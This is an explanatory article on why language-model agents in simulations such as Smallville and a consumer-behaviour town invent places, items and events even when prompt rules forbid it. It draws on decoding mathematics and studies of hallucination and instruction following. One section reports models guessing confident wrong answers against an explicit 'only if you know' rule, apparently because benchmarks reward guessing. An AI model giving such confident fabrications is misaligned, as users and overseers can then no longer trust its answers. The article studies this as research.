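# Invented places and actions in language-model agent simulations: why rules in the prompt do not fully ground planning

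## How a language-model agent chooses a place and an action

*LLM-Based Multi-Agent System for Simulating and Analyzing Marketing and Consumer Behavior* (Chu, Terhorst and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated town with ten locations. When a language model planned one resident's day there, it scheduled a 7 p.m. dinner with a friend at a "new bistro near Oak View Condos", which is not one of the ten.

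In some computer simulations, a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, decides what each simulated person does. Researchers use these simulations to test a discount before a shop offers it, to study how people move around a city, or to watch news spread through a village. *Generative Agents* (Park, Morris and colleagues, 2023) describes news spreading through Smallville, a simulated town with 25 residents. An agent is a program in which a language model repeatedly reads a description of the situation and chooses the next action. The environment is the simulated world, made up of the code and data that determine which places, objects and actions exist and what each action does. Grounding means tying what the model writes to what exists and is possible in that environment.

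Older simulations of this kind ran on hand-written rules. A rule could send a character only to a place that its programmer had entered, so invented places were hardly a problem. Park and colleagues point out, though, that nobody can write by hand all the behavior that an open world allows. A language model can produce much more of that behavior, but it does so as text, which can name places that don't exist in the simulation.

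### Tokens and sampling

A language model writes one token at a time. A token is a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark, and each model has a fixed vocabulary of them, usually tens or hundreds of thousands. At every step the model scores each token in the vocabulary, and a formula called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, give the example of the opening "So long and thanks for", after which "all" has a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. Sampling means drawing the next token at random according to these probabilities. The drawn token is added to the text, and the model scores the vocabulary again. A setting called temperature makes the probabilities more or less even before the draw. Some systems also discard the less likely tokens first, keeping only the k most probable (top-k)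 or the smallest set whose combined probability exceeds a threshold p (top-p), as *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) explains. All of these settings use only the tokens' probabilities, without checking them against the town's map.

Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, calculate that a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 9.5 × 10^93 continuations of twenty tokens. By the same arithmetic, there are about 3 × 10^23 strings of five tokens, roughly the length of a place name, and at most ten of them are on the map of the consumer town. Nearly all the others are gibberish, and a good model gives them almost no probability. But "new bistro near Oak View Condos" is ordinary English and a natural place to have dinner, so a model can give it a higher probability even though it isn't on the map.

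### One turn of the loop

Hydari and Iqbal represent an agent's turn as the chain S → Y → A → O → S′. The system starts in state S, the model produces output Y, code parses Y into an action A, the environment returns an observation O, and the state becomes S′.

The state has to become text before the model can use it. Smallville stores its world as a tree, with areas as branches and objects as leaves, and code turns the links into sentences, so a stove listed under a kitchen becomes "there is a stove in the kitchen". Each agent has its own partial copy of the tree, covering the places it knows, which can go out of date while the agent is elsewhere. *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations* (Lin, Ning and colleagues, 2025) writes the plan as p = Φ(b, g), where b is the agent's belief about the situation and g is the goal. The next state of the environment depends on the action and on the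 true state s, so a sensible plan can fail wherever b and s differ. The format of the text also affects accuracy. In *HalluWorld* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2026), every model tested made more errors about a small grid world when it was drawn in text characters than when it was given as a list of objects.

The prompt is all the text the model receives. In the consumer town, the prompt for daily planning runs to about 7,100 characters. It holds the resident's location, energy and money, some memories, the work routine, the location options and a set of rules. One rule tells the model to choose only from the known locations, and an instruction of this kind is called a prompt constraint. *CityReal* (2026), a more recent city simulator, gives the model the agent's current schedule block and intention, its location, memories, needs and finances, the places and people nearby, and the weather.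 Only some of an agent's memories go into the prompt. Smallville's code scores each memory for recency, importance and relevance to the present situation, and includes the top-ranked ones that fit. Chu and colleagues also store what residents agree in conversation, so a made-up name could in principle reappear in a later prompt as one of the resident's memories.

The model often answers in JSON, a text format made of named fields. One valid action from the consumer town has the time 12, the action "eat", the target "Local Diner" and a short description of a lunch break. The code looks up the target on the map and finds the diner at coordinates [3, 0], so it can move the agent there.

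This lookup must turn free text into an identifier, a name or number that the code recognizes. Until then, "Local Diner" and "new bistro near Oak View Condos" are both strings in a field called "target". The bistro plan had all the right fields and would have passed a check for well-formed JSON. The standard formulation of planning hides this step. *Understanding the planning of LLM agents* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) defines planning as producing a sequence of actions from the environment, the goal, the model's parameters and the prompt, where every action a_t belongs to an action space A (a_t ∈ A). A model that writes free text doesn't guarantee this, so another part of the system has to.

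Designers can narrow the choice that the model makes at each step. Smallville's code lists the areas that an agent knows of, asks the model to pick the most suitable one, and repeats the question inside that area until it reaches the lowest level of the location tree. When a student named Eddy Lin plans a short walk, the model picks his family's house from a list of six areas, and then picks the garden. Each question has only a few valid answers, but the model replies in text and could still name a place that isn't on the list. In AgentSociety, an open-source city simulator that *When Plausible Is Not Realistic* (2026) examines, the model selects a category of place, a subtype and a search radius. It doesn't have to name a particular café, but the category must exist in the code.

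Once the place has been found, the consumer town's code handles a purchase by checking where the resident is and how much money is left. If the resident is elsewhere, they travel there first. If they don't have enough money, they may skip the meal, put it off or buy something cheaper. After a successful purchase, the code updates the resident's money and energy and writes a log entry, and the next prompt starts from this updated state.

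### Four ways a choice can go wrong

The bistro is an invented entity: a place, object or menu item that the model names and the environment does not contain.

An agent can also refer to a real entity by the wrong name. In *MIRAGE-Bench*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) describe an agent on a web page that tries to click button "339" when the button's identifier is "a339". They suggest that the other identifiers on the page, most of them plain numbers, may have misled it. The agent meant the right button, but a program that compares strings exactly would find no match for "339", just as it would find none for the bistro. The consumer town may contain a similar error. Its map lists a café called "The Coffee Shop", but in one sample conversation two residents arrange to meet at the "Local Café". That could be the same café or an invented one, and an exact comparison can't show which.

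An action can also fail when every name in it is correct. *Embodied Agent Interface* (Li, Zhao et al., 2024) gives the example of a household agent that tries to fetch an object from a box without opening the box first. The action fails because of an unmet precondition, a condition that must be true before the action can happen. An action is admissible if the environment can carry it out in its current state, so fetching from a closed box is inadmissible even though the box exists. Among older models, unmet preconditions were more common than invented names. In one of the two simulators that Li and colleagues used, GPT-4o's plans for 100 tasks failed 36 times because of a missing step and once because of an invented object or action.

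The last failure is a valid but unsuitable choice. As Smallville's agents learned of more places, some began going to the bar for lunch, although Park and colleagues had meant it for get-togethers later in the day. The bar exists and the agents can reach it, so the code does not reject the choice.

The line between an unmet precondition and an unsuitable choice depends on what the builder wrote into the environment. In Smallville, a few agents entered shops after they had closed at around 5 p.m., and some entered a one-person dormitory bathroom that was already occupied. If the code enforces opening hours, entering a closed shop is an unmet precondition and the action fails. If it doesn't, the agent can enter, and the choice is only unsuitable. Park and colleagues suggest adding such norms to the description of the place, for example by calling the room a "one-person bathroom". This gives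 the model better information but doesn't prevent an agent from entering when the room is occupied.

These distinctions matter because detecting each failure takes different information. A list of names is enough to flag the bistro and button "339". Catching the closed box takes the current state of the world as well. Lunch at the bar takes a judgment about what people normally do, and a simulation usually has no table for that. (It is partly what the language model was there to provide.)

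### What "hallucination" means here

Researchers commonly call an invented place like the bistro a hallucination, a word more often used for a chatbot's factual errors. In *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025) argue that the two uses share a structure but differ in what counts as the truth. In question answering, the truth is the real world. Their example is a model stating that Haruki Murakami won the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature, which Jon Fosse won. For an agent, the truth is the environment. They describe an agent that has to press "Submit" on a payment page whose only buttons are "Confirm Payment" and "Cancel", and that tries to click a submit button anyway. Most payment forms probably do have a submit button, but the click is a hallucination because this page doesn't.

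General knowledge can't show whether a plan fits the simulated world, and it can even cause errors. One Smallville resident said that her neighbor Adam Smith wrote *Wealth of Nations*, which is true only of the eighteenth-century economist with the same name. The bistro is even harder to catch with general knowledge, because nothing known about the real world contradicts it.

Lin and colleagues distinguish two kinds of hallucination in text generation. Factuality hallucinations conflict with verifiable facts about the world, while faithfulness hallucinations depart from the user's input. The second kind is closer to what happens when an agent names a place missing from the prompt's list. Such a place is usually missing from the environment too, but not always. If a new shop opens and the agent's list is out of date, naming the shop departs from the prompt even though the shop exists in the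 town.

Authors also disagree about how broadly to define "hallucination", which makes their counts hard to compare. Liu and colleagues reserve the term for false beliefs about the reference world and treat a bad plan built on correct beliefs as a planning error. Zhang and colleagues similarly classify clicking a nonexistent button as a hallucination, but trying to move without first standing up as flawed planning. Lin and colleagues also include plans that omit a necessary step or put steps in the wrong order. The unopened box could count as a hallucination under this broader definition, but would normally be a planning mistake under the other two. "Invented entity" is a more convenient term for measurement because anyone with the environment's list of names can check it.

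### Where a constraint can act

A constraint on the agent's choice can act in the prompt, during decoding or after generation. In the prompt, a written rule or a list of valid places makes the listed names more likely, and Jurafsky and Martin note that prompts which spell out the possible answers lead to better performance, but the model can still generate other names. During decoding, when the system picks each token, constrained decoding sets the probability of disallowed tokens to zero, so the model can produce only permitted strings. After generation, an entity check compares the finished name with the environment's list, or a guard blocks an action that breaks a stated rule. A repair policy then determines whether the simulation rejects the action, retries, replaces it, drops it or adds the missing entity to the world.

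Chu and colleagues' model invented a bistro despite a rule in the prompt. They list constrained decoding and checks on location names as future work.

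## What builders of simulated towns have reported

Chu and colleagues built their town to test the effect of a price cut. Eleven residents, aged 22 to 35 and with jobs ranging from barista to software engineer, worked, shopped, chatted and ate there for one simulated week. Midweek, a fried chicken shop cut its prices by 20%. DeepSeek-V3, a language model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, generated the residents' daily plans, meal choices and conversations.

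Every resident must plan breakfast, lunch and dinner each day. Those who eat out can choose a café, a fast-food shop or a family restaurant. Meals give residents energy and produce the sales figures that the study is about, so a mistake in the name of a restaurant or dish matters more here than most other mistakes.

### A bistro, a smoothie and a cup of coffee

The model proposed the new bistro although its prompt already listed the town's locations. To make such plans rarer, Chu and colleagues added stricter instructions to the prompt, such as "Only choose from the following known locations", but they report that the risk remained. They don't say whether the model proposed the bistro before or after this change. The plan therefore shows that a model can depart from a list of options in its prompt, but it is weaker evidence that a model will do so when explicitly told to stay on the list.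 The only other evidence for that is the builders' judgment, which they don't support with a second example or a count.

The bistro plan had the description "Dinner plans with Sophie", and Sophie is another resident. The code stores what residents agree on, so an invented meeting place could disrupt the evening plans of both. Chu and colleagues don't say whether Sophie also planned to go to the bistro.

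The "Local Café", where two residents arrange to meet in a sample conversation, also appears in an example of how residents buy food. A resident plans to eat at the fried chicken shop but remembers that her friend Lisa prefers the Local Café, so she changes her plan, checks her wallet, travels there and buys a meal. If this example comes from a real run, the code must have matched the name to one of the town's shops. If Chu and colleagues wrote it as an illustration, they made the same kind of slip as the model, using a natural name for a café instead of the one on the map.

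Residents also invented things to buy. Some planned to "go buy a smoothie", but no shop in the town sells smoothies. The environment could not carry out the purchase, which caused an execution error. Checking place names would not have caught this error, because the resident may name a real shop. The code would also have to check the item against that shop's menu.

In a related error, a resident might have only a coffee in the morning, as if it were breakfast, though a coffee restores too little energy to replace a meal. The shop and the coffee both exist, so the purchase goes through. Chu and colleagues class both the coffee and the smoothie as confusions about what an activity means, but a program that checks names against a list can detect only the smoothie.

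How often the residents broke the rules also depended on the model. DeepSeek-V3 followed them fairly reliably, while llama2, an older model from Meta, sometimes broke them under prompts with the same structure. Chu and colleagues conclude that using the same prompts isn't enough to reproduce a simulation, because another model may behave differently. That seems right, but the comparison is informal, since they don't report the number of runs or violations for either model.

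### From a missed meal to a "dead agent"

In the consumer town, an invented restaurant can leave a resident unable to act for the rest of the day, rather than just making the resident eat somewhere else.

Each resident has an energy level that falls every hour, even at rest, and falls further with work and travel. A restaurant meal adds 40 points. If the day's plan names a restaurant or dish that the code does not recognize, the purchase fails and the resident gains no energy. After several missed meals, the level drops below 20 and the program requests an emergency re-plan with a stricter prompt focused on food. If the new plan also fails and the level reaches zero, the program marks the resident as non-functional, a state Chu and colleagues call a "dead agent". The resident can no longer travel or act, so the program moves them directly home, where sleep restores their energy overnight,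 and they rejoin the town the next morning.

A resident who plans lunch at an invented place may not run low on energy until the evening. An observer can't tell the cause from the energy level alone, because a skipped breakfast or a coffee in place of lunch would look the same. Chu and colleagues discuss this problem under the heading "undetected starvation" and note that such failures are hard to spot in real time when many agents are running.

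Their safety net keeps the simulation running by dealing with the resident's hunger, but it doesn't correct the invented place name. The emergency re-plan is another prompt to the same model, which could return another place that isn't on the map. Moving the resident home is more dependable because it runs entirely in code and needs no place name from the model. However, a resident who collapses at noon buys nothing for the rest of the day, so the shops lose a customer for reasons unrelated to the discount.

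Chu and colleagues describe how the program handles a starving resident in more detail than how it handles the bistro. They don't say whether the code prompts the model again, picks a real restaurant or drops the dinner. To prevent such errors, they propose constrained decoding, checks on location names, verification by an ensemble of models, and a hybrid of hand-written logic and the language model, but they tested none of these.

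### Smallville's free-text actions

The consumer town follows the design of Smallville, which ran on gpt-3.5-turbo. Park and colleagues ran Smallville for two simulated days and then looked for erratic behavior. They found residents having lunch at the bar, entering closed shops and walking into an occupied bathroom. None of the errors they listed involved an invented place.

Part of the reason may be how Smallville prompts for a location. The consumer town's model writes a whole day's plan, including times and targets, in response to one long prompt. Smallville's model first generates what the resident will do, then chooses where in response to short prompts that each list the known places. The model may be less likely to make up a place when it has just read six real ones and has only the location to choose.

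An invented item also has fewer ways to cause an error in Smallville. A resident's action is a sentence in ordinary English, and only the location has to match the tree of areas and objects. Park and colleagues print an afternoon plan for Eddy Lin that suggests fruit, nuts or a granola bar as a snack. The code has to find a place for Eddy to eat, but the design doesn't require a granola bar to be there. Even an object's state comes from the model. When the café owner Isabella makes an espresso, the program prompts the model for the state of the coffee machine, and the state changes from "off" to "brewing coffee".

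In Smallville, a plan to buy a smoothie would probably have succeeded without anyone noticing a problem. The resident would have walked to the café, and the model would have described a blender or a counter to match the plan. In the consumer town, the same plan fails because the shop has a menu with prices and the code has to subtract money from a balance. The lack of invented items in the Smallville report is therefore weak evidence of how often the model invented them.

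Park and colleagues did find inventions in what the residents remembered. In an interview, Isabella correctly said that her neighbor Sam was running in the local election, but added that "he's going to make an announcement tomorrow", which the two had never discussed. Another resident, Tom, by contrast, remembered that he was supposed to talk about the election with Isabella at her Valentine's Day party, but wasn't sure there was a party. The program had retrieved his memory of the plan to talk but not his memory of hearing about the party, and the model didn't make up the missing information.

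In the interviews, Park and colleagues asked the residents whether they knew of one another, and 6 of the 453 answers (1.3%) were hallucinations. They also asked about the party and the election. When a resident claimed to know, they looked for the conversation in that resident's memory stream, the full log of what the resident had experienced. By the end of the two days, thirteen residents knew about the party and eight about Sam's candidacy, and none of them had hallucinated it.

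The 1.3% figure measures how often agents falsely claimed to know someone, so it isn't an estimate of how often they invent places. A question such as "Do you know of Maria Lopez?" supplies a real name, and the model only has to say yes or no and add some details, whereas a model planning a dinner has to come up with the place's name on its own.

Park and colleagues warn that someone could use a carefully worded conversation to convince an agent of a past event that never occurred. A tip about a restaurant that doesn't exist could mislead an agent in the same way. Smallville's list of known areas would offer some protection, since it comes from the environment tree and not from what residents have told each other.

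### Traffic jams, festival crowds and text games

Many other simulations describe their world to the model in text. *LLM-based NPCs in Video Games* (2026), a survey of 42 papers on game characters that run on language models, counts 33 in which the prompt includes a summary of the character's inventory, the objects in the scene or the surroundings. In 15 of the 42, the model writes only speech and does not control movement or the game's state. If the model invents a sword in one of those games, the character says something false, but no action fails as a result.

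Builders of traffic and crowd simulations have reported invented events. *GATSim* (2025) simulates daily travel on a small network of 13 junctions with roads and two metro lines, and uses Alibaba's Qwen models to plan each traveler's day. On the first day of a run, one agent wrote that "traffic on Ave_3 has been consistently congested during the morning commute", although it had no earlier experience of that road. Ave_3 is on the map, so checking place names would not have caught the error. A program would have to compare the claim with the agent's travel record.

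Such a note can affect later days because the program stores an agent's reflections and uses them as input for the next day's plan. The traveler could keep avoiding a clear road because of traffic jams that never happened. These detours look like normal behavior, whereas an invented restaurant in a simulated town tends to produce an error when an agent tries to eat there.

The agents in *GATSim* also frequently proposed invalid paths, which its builders attributed to the model's limited spatial understanding. A path can be invalid even if every road in it exists, for example when two consecutive roads don't meet. The agents did not always follow written instructions either. One kept talking to the same person about the same event, although the prompt told it to avoid repetitive conversations. The builders suspect that models are less likely to follow instructions in long prompts, and they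 advise putting often-forgotten instructions at the end and repeating critical ones. For hard constraints, they recommend checks in code that report the error to the model and request a new plan.

Ntarouis and Geraerts (2026), in *Generative Agents in Crowd Simulation*, report a similar invention at a simulated festival. When they interviewed agents about their experiences, one agent wrongly assumed that people were leaving the concert hall. The simulation ran on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which they say tended to fill gaps in the context with assumptions. They describe the errors as minor, and this one did no harm because it came up only in an interview.

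Ntarouis and Geraerts also simulated an evacuation scenario in which one group of agents stood at an emergency exit, with no sign of danger, and a second group then entered the room. Of the 25 people who watched the replay, 92% thought the second group became more inclined to leave after seeing the first. If seeing others at an exit can move a crowd, an agent's false belief that others are leaving could by itself start a small evacuation, though Ntarouis and Geraerts don't report that this happened.

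Text games are closer to the consumer town, because their code has to match each action to an object. *Outwit, Outplay, Out-Generate*, by Thudium, Cimini and colleagues, describes a game modeled on the television show *Survivor*, with GPT-4 playing the contestants. The prompt lists the valid verbs, such as "get", "drop" and "give", but the agents may phrase their actions freely. A second language model maps each action to a verb, item or person, and the code checks whether the action is possible. The paper gives the example of an agent that hallucinates an item and tries to pick it up, but doesn't describe a particular incident.

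In the *Survivor* game, the program writes an agent's failed attempt into its memory, so a later prompt can include the fact that there was no such item. If no valid verb fits the agent's sentence, the program also asks for another action. Chu and colleagues describe no such feedback for a resident of the consumer town whose restaurant doesn't exist, and that resident could plan the same dinner again the next day. The game's feedback covers only part of what its agents did, though. In one set of 23 games, 72.6% of their actions were conversations, and the program doesn't check whether an item mentioned in a conversation exists. A summary of the conversation then goes into both agents' memories.

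Wrong names for real things also cause problems in text games. *STORY2GAME* (2025) presents a system that turns a generated story into a playable text game. When an action in the story failed to compile, the most common reason was that the model had misidentified an object, usually by adding an adjective that was not in the original description of the room, character or item. If the game contains a key and the model writes "rusty key", the compiler can't determine whether they are the same key. Deleting all the adjectives doesn't help, because a game with a red key and a blue key needs them. Most actions did compile, and a player can often get around a broken one by trying something else. The simulated resident who wants to meet at the "Local Café" has the same naming problem, but there is no human player to work around it.

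A study of generative agents in *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* (2025) found that hallucinations could cause unrealistic behavior, but that some filled logical gaps and made the simulation more realistic. This is plausible for conversation, where a resident can mention a cousin in another city and sound more like a person without causing problems for the simulation. The bistro also fills a gap, since a town with three places to eat could use another. But a resident who goes there needs coordinates, a menu and a price, which the environment doesn't have.

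Two simulators from 2026 rely less on the model to stay within the rules. *GenWorld* (Li, Lan and colleagues, 2026) simulates 196,608 residents of the Japanese city of Higashihiroshima. For each decision, the program works out a finite set of candidate actions, checks the model's answer and logs whether it passed. If the answer is invalid, the program uses a fixed rule instead. The model makes its choices before the run. During the run, residents draw their actions from tables of those choices, so the model generates no new text that could introduce an invented place.

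*AgenticMobility* (2026) uses a stricter rule. Its code checks each traveler's route and departure time against the allowed values, gives the model feedback after an invalid attempt, and ends the experiment if the third attempt fails. This protects the data but can waste a long run. A fallback rule would let the run continue, but the data would then mix choices made by the program with choices made by the model. Researchers can separate the two afterwards if they keep a log like the one in Higashihiroshima.

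### Why the reports give no rate

These cases show that language models put things into simulations that the environment doesn't contain, and that these inventions can have later effects through an agent's memory, schedule or energy level, but not how often this happens. Eleven residents who plan three meals a day for a week make 231 meal plans. One invented restaurant among them would be a rate of about 0.4%, and twenty would be almost 9%. Chu and colleagues give one example and no total, so either rate is possible.

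The other reports don't establish how often models invent places or actions. *GATSim* describes invalid paths as frequent but gives no number. *STORY2GAME* measures the share of actions that compile, but a misidentified object is only one of the reasons an action can fail.

The examples are also a biased sample. Builders notice an invented name when it stops a purchase or starves a resident. They are less likely to notice one that the code silently drops or replaces, or one that passes as harmless text, as a smoothie could in Smallville. This would make the problem look rarer than it is. But a builder listing limitations will pick a striking example, which readers may take for typical. All of these cases come from models released in 2025 or earlier, and newer models may make such mistakes less often.

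The reports give even less evidence of how much the written rule helps. None of these builders ran the same town with and without the sentence about known locations, which they would have to do several times because sampling makes every run different. Chu and colleagues added the sentence and found that the risk remained, but this would be true whether invented places had fallen from twenty a week to one or had not fallen at all.

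## Why a rule written in the prompt leaves room for invented names

Adding "Only choose from the following known locations" to a prompt can make invented names much rarer, but it can't rule them out, because it doesn't restrict which tokens the model can write.

### What the rule does to the probabilities

If z_i is the model's score for token i, which can be any positive or negative number, the softmax gives that token the probability

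p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

where T is the temperature and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, so that the probabilities add up to 1. The exponential function, exp, is greater than zero for every number. A token with a very low score therefore gets a very low probability, but not zero. (A computer can round an extremely small probability down to zero, but a common word that fits the sentence is unlikely to be that improbable.)

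*Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes the next token as a draw from P(y_t | x, y_1:t−1), where x is the prompt and y_1:t−1 is what the model has written so far. The rule about known locations is part of x, and it affects the draw only by changing the scores the model assigns to possible next tokens. Suppose the model is filling in the "target" field at temperature 1, and "new" and "Local" would be equally likely without the rule. If the rule lowers the score of "new" by 5, the odds of "new" against "Local" fall by a factor of e^5, or about 148. If it lowers the score by 10, they fall by a factor of about 22,000.

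The probability of a whole name is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before it. When a model samples from its full vocabulary, every factor is above zero, so the product is too. The model can therefore still write "new bistro near Oak View Condos" under any written rule. This doesn't show how often that will happen, because the same argument applies to a string of random letters, which a good model would almost never write as a place for dinner.

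Many systems choose only from the most probable tokens. Greedy decoding always takes the top one, while top-k and top-p sampling discard the less probable ones. If "Local" has a probability of 0.97 and "new" has 0.01, neither greedy decoding nor top-p sampling with a threshold of 0.9 will write "new" at that point. But these methods keep whatever the model ranks highest. If a resident has just agreed to try somewhere different and "new" has a probability of 0.6, greedy decoding will write it every time. These methods also work one token at a time, so after "Local" they may allow both "Diner" and "Café" even though only "Local Diner" is on the map. Constrained decoding would remove "Café" however high it ranked.

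Models break written rules even under greedy decoding, which turns off random sampling. Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, used greedy decoding to test 15 models on prompts with one to twelve rules, such as writing exactly three paragraphs or avoiding a certain letter. A program checked each rule, and the models passed only 42.8% of 314,108 checks. Many of those rules are harder to follow than choosing from a list of ten places, so this figure can't be used to estimate how often models break rules in a simulated town.

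### How small risks add up

Even a low rate of invention matters in a simulation that makes many choices. If each of the consumer town's 11 residents plans 10 actions a day, which is an assumed figure, the model makes 11 × 7 × 10 = 770 choices in the week. Let p be the chance that any one of them names something that doesn't exist. If the choices are independent, the chance of at least one invented entity during the week is

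1 − (1 − p)^770

At an error rate of 0.1%, the chance of at least one invented entity in a week is about 54%, although the expected number is 0.77. At 1%, the chance is above 99.9%, with about eight invented entities expected. A 95% chance of a week with none requires an error rate of about one in 15,000. In a city of 200,000 residents with the same schedule, the model would make two million choices a day, so even a rate of one in a million would produce about two invented entities daily.

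The choices are probably not independent. Because one response covers a resident's whole day, a model that has invented a bistro for lunch may send the resident back there for dinner. The residents also share one model and similar prompts, so whatever leads the model to invent a place for one resident may lead it to do the same for others.

If errors cluster, the chance of a week with at least one invented entity can be much lower than the formula suggests. In the extreme case, the ten choices in a daily plan are either all valid or all invented. The town then has 77 independent plans, and at the same average error rate of 0.1%, that chance falls from 54% to about 7%. The expected number of invented entities is still 0.77, because each bad plan contains ten of them.

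### Habits learned from ordinary text

The number of rules in a prompt and the model's tendency to guess when it doesn't know the answer could both raise the error rate. Researchers have measured both outside simulated towns. The other causes discussed here are conjecture, because no builder of a simulated town has varied them one at a time.

One conjecture is that the model carries over associations from its training. People in real towns often meet friends for dinner at bistros, so a model trained on text about real towns should give "bistro" a fairly high probability in a dinner plan.

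Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, explain why such training leads to plausible errors even if the training text contains none. They compare writing a valid answer with judging whether a given answer is valid. For a model that has only learned to predict text, before any later training to make it more helpful or accurate, they prove that

err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

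Here err is the probability that the model writes an error. The term err_iiv, short for "is it valid", is the error rate when the model's probabilities are used to classify answers from an even mix of valid and wrong ones. |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid answers and of plausible wrong ones, and δ is a mismatch between the model's probabilities and those of the training text, which the paper argues is small. The bound is high for birthdays. No pattern links a name to a date, and each person has 364 wrong dates for one right one, so a model that never saw the date can't tell which is right.

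The map of a simulated town is just as arbitrary. A model can't tell from its knowledge of English that this town has a "Local Diner" and no "Local Café", so the theorem explains why it needs a list of locations. But the prompt contains that list, so the model only has to look a name up to judge whether it is valid. If it can do this reliably, err_iiv is close to zero and the theorem no longer implies any errors. The theorem therefore doesn't explain why a model would use a name that isn't on the list.

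But having the information in the prompt isn't always enough. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, the model behind the consumer town, how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 in each of ten trials, when the correct answer is 1. Counting letters is difficult for a model that reads tokens, so this is weak evidence about copying a name from a list. Other researchers have tested the influence of familiar associations more directly, by removing objects that a household agent's task normally requires.

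### A field with no good answer

Residents of the consumer town must include every meal in the day's plan, and the code needs a target for each meal. If a resident wants a quiet dinner near a friend's apartment and none of the town's three places to eat is suitable, the model still has to fill in the target field.

Language models also often guess on factual questions when they don't know the answer. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of Adam Tauman Kalai, one of the paper's authors. Their prompt told the model to reply with a date only if it knew, but it broke this rule in all three attempts, giving a different wrong date each time.

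*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) attributes hallucinations to developers choosing and tuning models with tests that reward guessing. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with probability q of being right earns q points on average, so guessing is better than abstaining whenever q is above zero. If a wrong answer loses L points, guessing is better only when q is greater than L/(1 + L), which is 50% for a penalty of one point and 75% for a penalty of three.

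OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost all of the 4,326 short factual questions in SimpleQA and got more than three quarters wrong. GPT-5-mini abstained more often and made far fewer errors. But o4-mini had slightly higher accuracy, so ranking the two models by accuracy alone would favor the one that guessed more.

If this explanation is right, changing the reward should change the behavior. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) describes training models with a reward for saying "I don't know". Moderate rewards significantly reduced wrong answers without severely reducing performance, particularly in larger models.

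A written instruction can also have a large effect. *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) tested GPT-4o-mini on 100 questions that came with no supporting text. The model answered all 100 by default, but none when it was instructed to abstain if evidence was missing. The contrast is somewhat exaggerated, because only replies that began with "ABSTAIN" counted as abstaining, and a model without the instruction had little reason to begin that way. Still, the instruction worked on every question, whereas "if you know" failed in all three of Kalai's attempts, possibly because all 100 questions lacked evidence and the model never had to judge whether it knew the answer.

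These experiments measure guessing on factual questions. The same habit may lead a model to put an invented restaurant in the "target" field, but this is conjecture. If it does, a valid option such as "eat at home" or "none of these" might help more than a stricter warning, though none of the builders of the simulated towns has reported comparing the two.

### Many rules in one prompt

The rule about locations is one of many in the consumer town's prompt, and models follow rules less reliably as the number of rules grows. *Instruction Stacking Collapse* (2026) measured how often models followed each rule while solving math problems. Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed a single rule 95.5% of the time, but when given 20 rules, it followed 59.1% of them. GPT-5-mini's rate fell from 93.6% to 20.6%.

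Eliav (2026), in *Prompt Design at Scale*, asked five models for short essays that followed between 10 and 160 rules, most of them about words to include or avoid. Claude Sonnet 5 followed every rule in 94% of its essays with 10 rules, 24% with 40 and none with 80. The other four models were also at or near zero with 80 rules. This measure makes the decline look steeper than it is for any single rule. A model that independently followed each rule 95% of the time would follow all 80 in fewer than 2% of its essays. For the bistro, the useful figure is how often the model follows the one rule about locations.

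How much compliance falls as rules are added to a prompt depends on the kind of rule. Across the 15 models Vasileva tested, the average pass rate for any given rule was about 72% × 0.922^(k−1), where k is the number of rules in the prompt, so each added rule lowered the rate by about 8%. Compliance fell fastest for rules that require the model to keep track of something throughout its answer, such as a word count. It hardly fell for a ban on one particular word, which models obeyed 98% of the time when it was the only rule and about 90% of the time overall.

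Choosing a place from a list is more like avoiding a word than counting words, which suggests that the model should follow the location rule fairly well. The location rule is probably harder to follow than a ban on a single word, though, because it forbids every name except ten and the model has to apply it again for each activity in the day's plan.

Vasileva also gave the models some prompts in which two rules conflicted. When one rule required a word and another banned a letter in that word, the models included the word in 73% of cases and never obeyed the ban. When one rule asked for numbers and another banned digits, they usually avoided digits. A similar conflict may arise when a resident's plan calls for a meal that no listed place offers, but these results don't predict which instruction the model would break.

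Kutomanov (2026), in *Instruction Capacity*, measured how many rules of the same kind GPT-4o mini, an older model, could follow at once. Each rule told the model to replace one word with another in a meaningless text, and a program checked 642,430 replacements. The model could follow about 37 or 38 rules while making 95% of the replacements correctly, but only 18 or 19 when every word in the text needed replacing. A model may therefore follow a rule it has to apply once and still make mistakes when it has to apply the rule throughout a long plan.

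In *AGENTIF* (2025), a test built from the instructions of real agent applications, prompts averaged 1,723 words and about 12 rules, and models rarely followed the longest prompts perfectly. The consumer town's planning prompt is shorter, at roughly 1,200 words, so the model can probably still recall the list. Eliav also hid facts in a made-up reference book, and all five models recalled them almost perfectly from texts of up to about 64,000 tokens, many times longer than the town's prompt. Competing rules are a more likely problem than length.

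Models can also become less accurate at following rules as a conversation gets longer. In SEQUOR, an experiment Kutomanov reviews, models had to follow the same rules over 50 turns of dialogue. Their accuracy fell by more than 11% with one rule and by more than 38% with several. This decline may matter less in the consumer town, where code builds a new prompt for each plan and can repeat the rule every time. In another experiment Kutomanov reviews, repeating all the requirements at the end of the input raised the share that models fulfilled by about 22 percentage points.

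### Variety, memory and conversation

A model might also invent places to avoid repeating itself. If a resident's memories show dinner at the Local Diner four nights in a row, a "new bistro" offers a change that the list doesn't. This is the least supported of the proposed causes, and models often repeat themselves too much. *GATSim*'s traveler kept returning to the same conversation, and Kutomanov reviews a test in which about 45% of very long answers degenerated into repetition.

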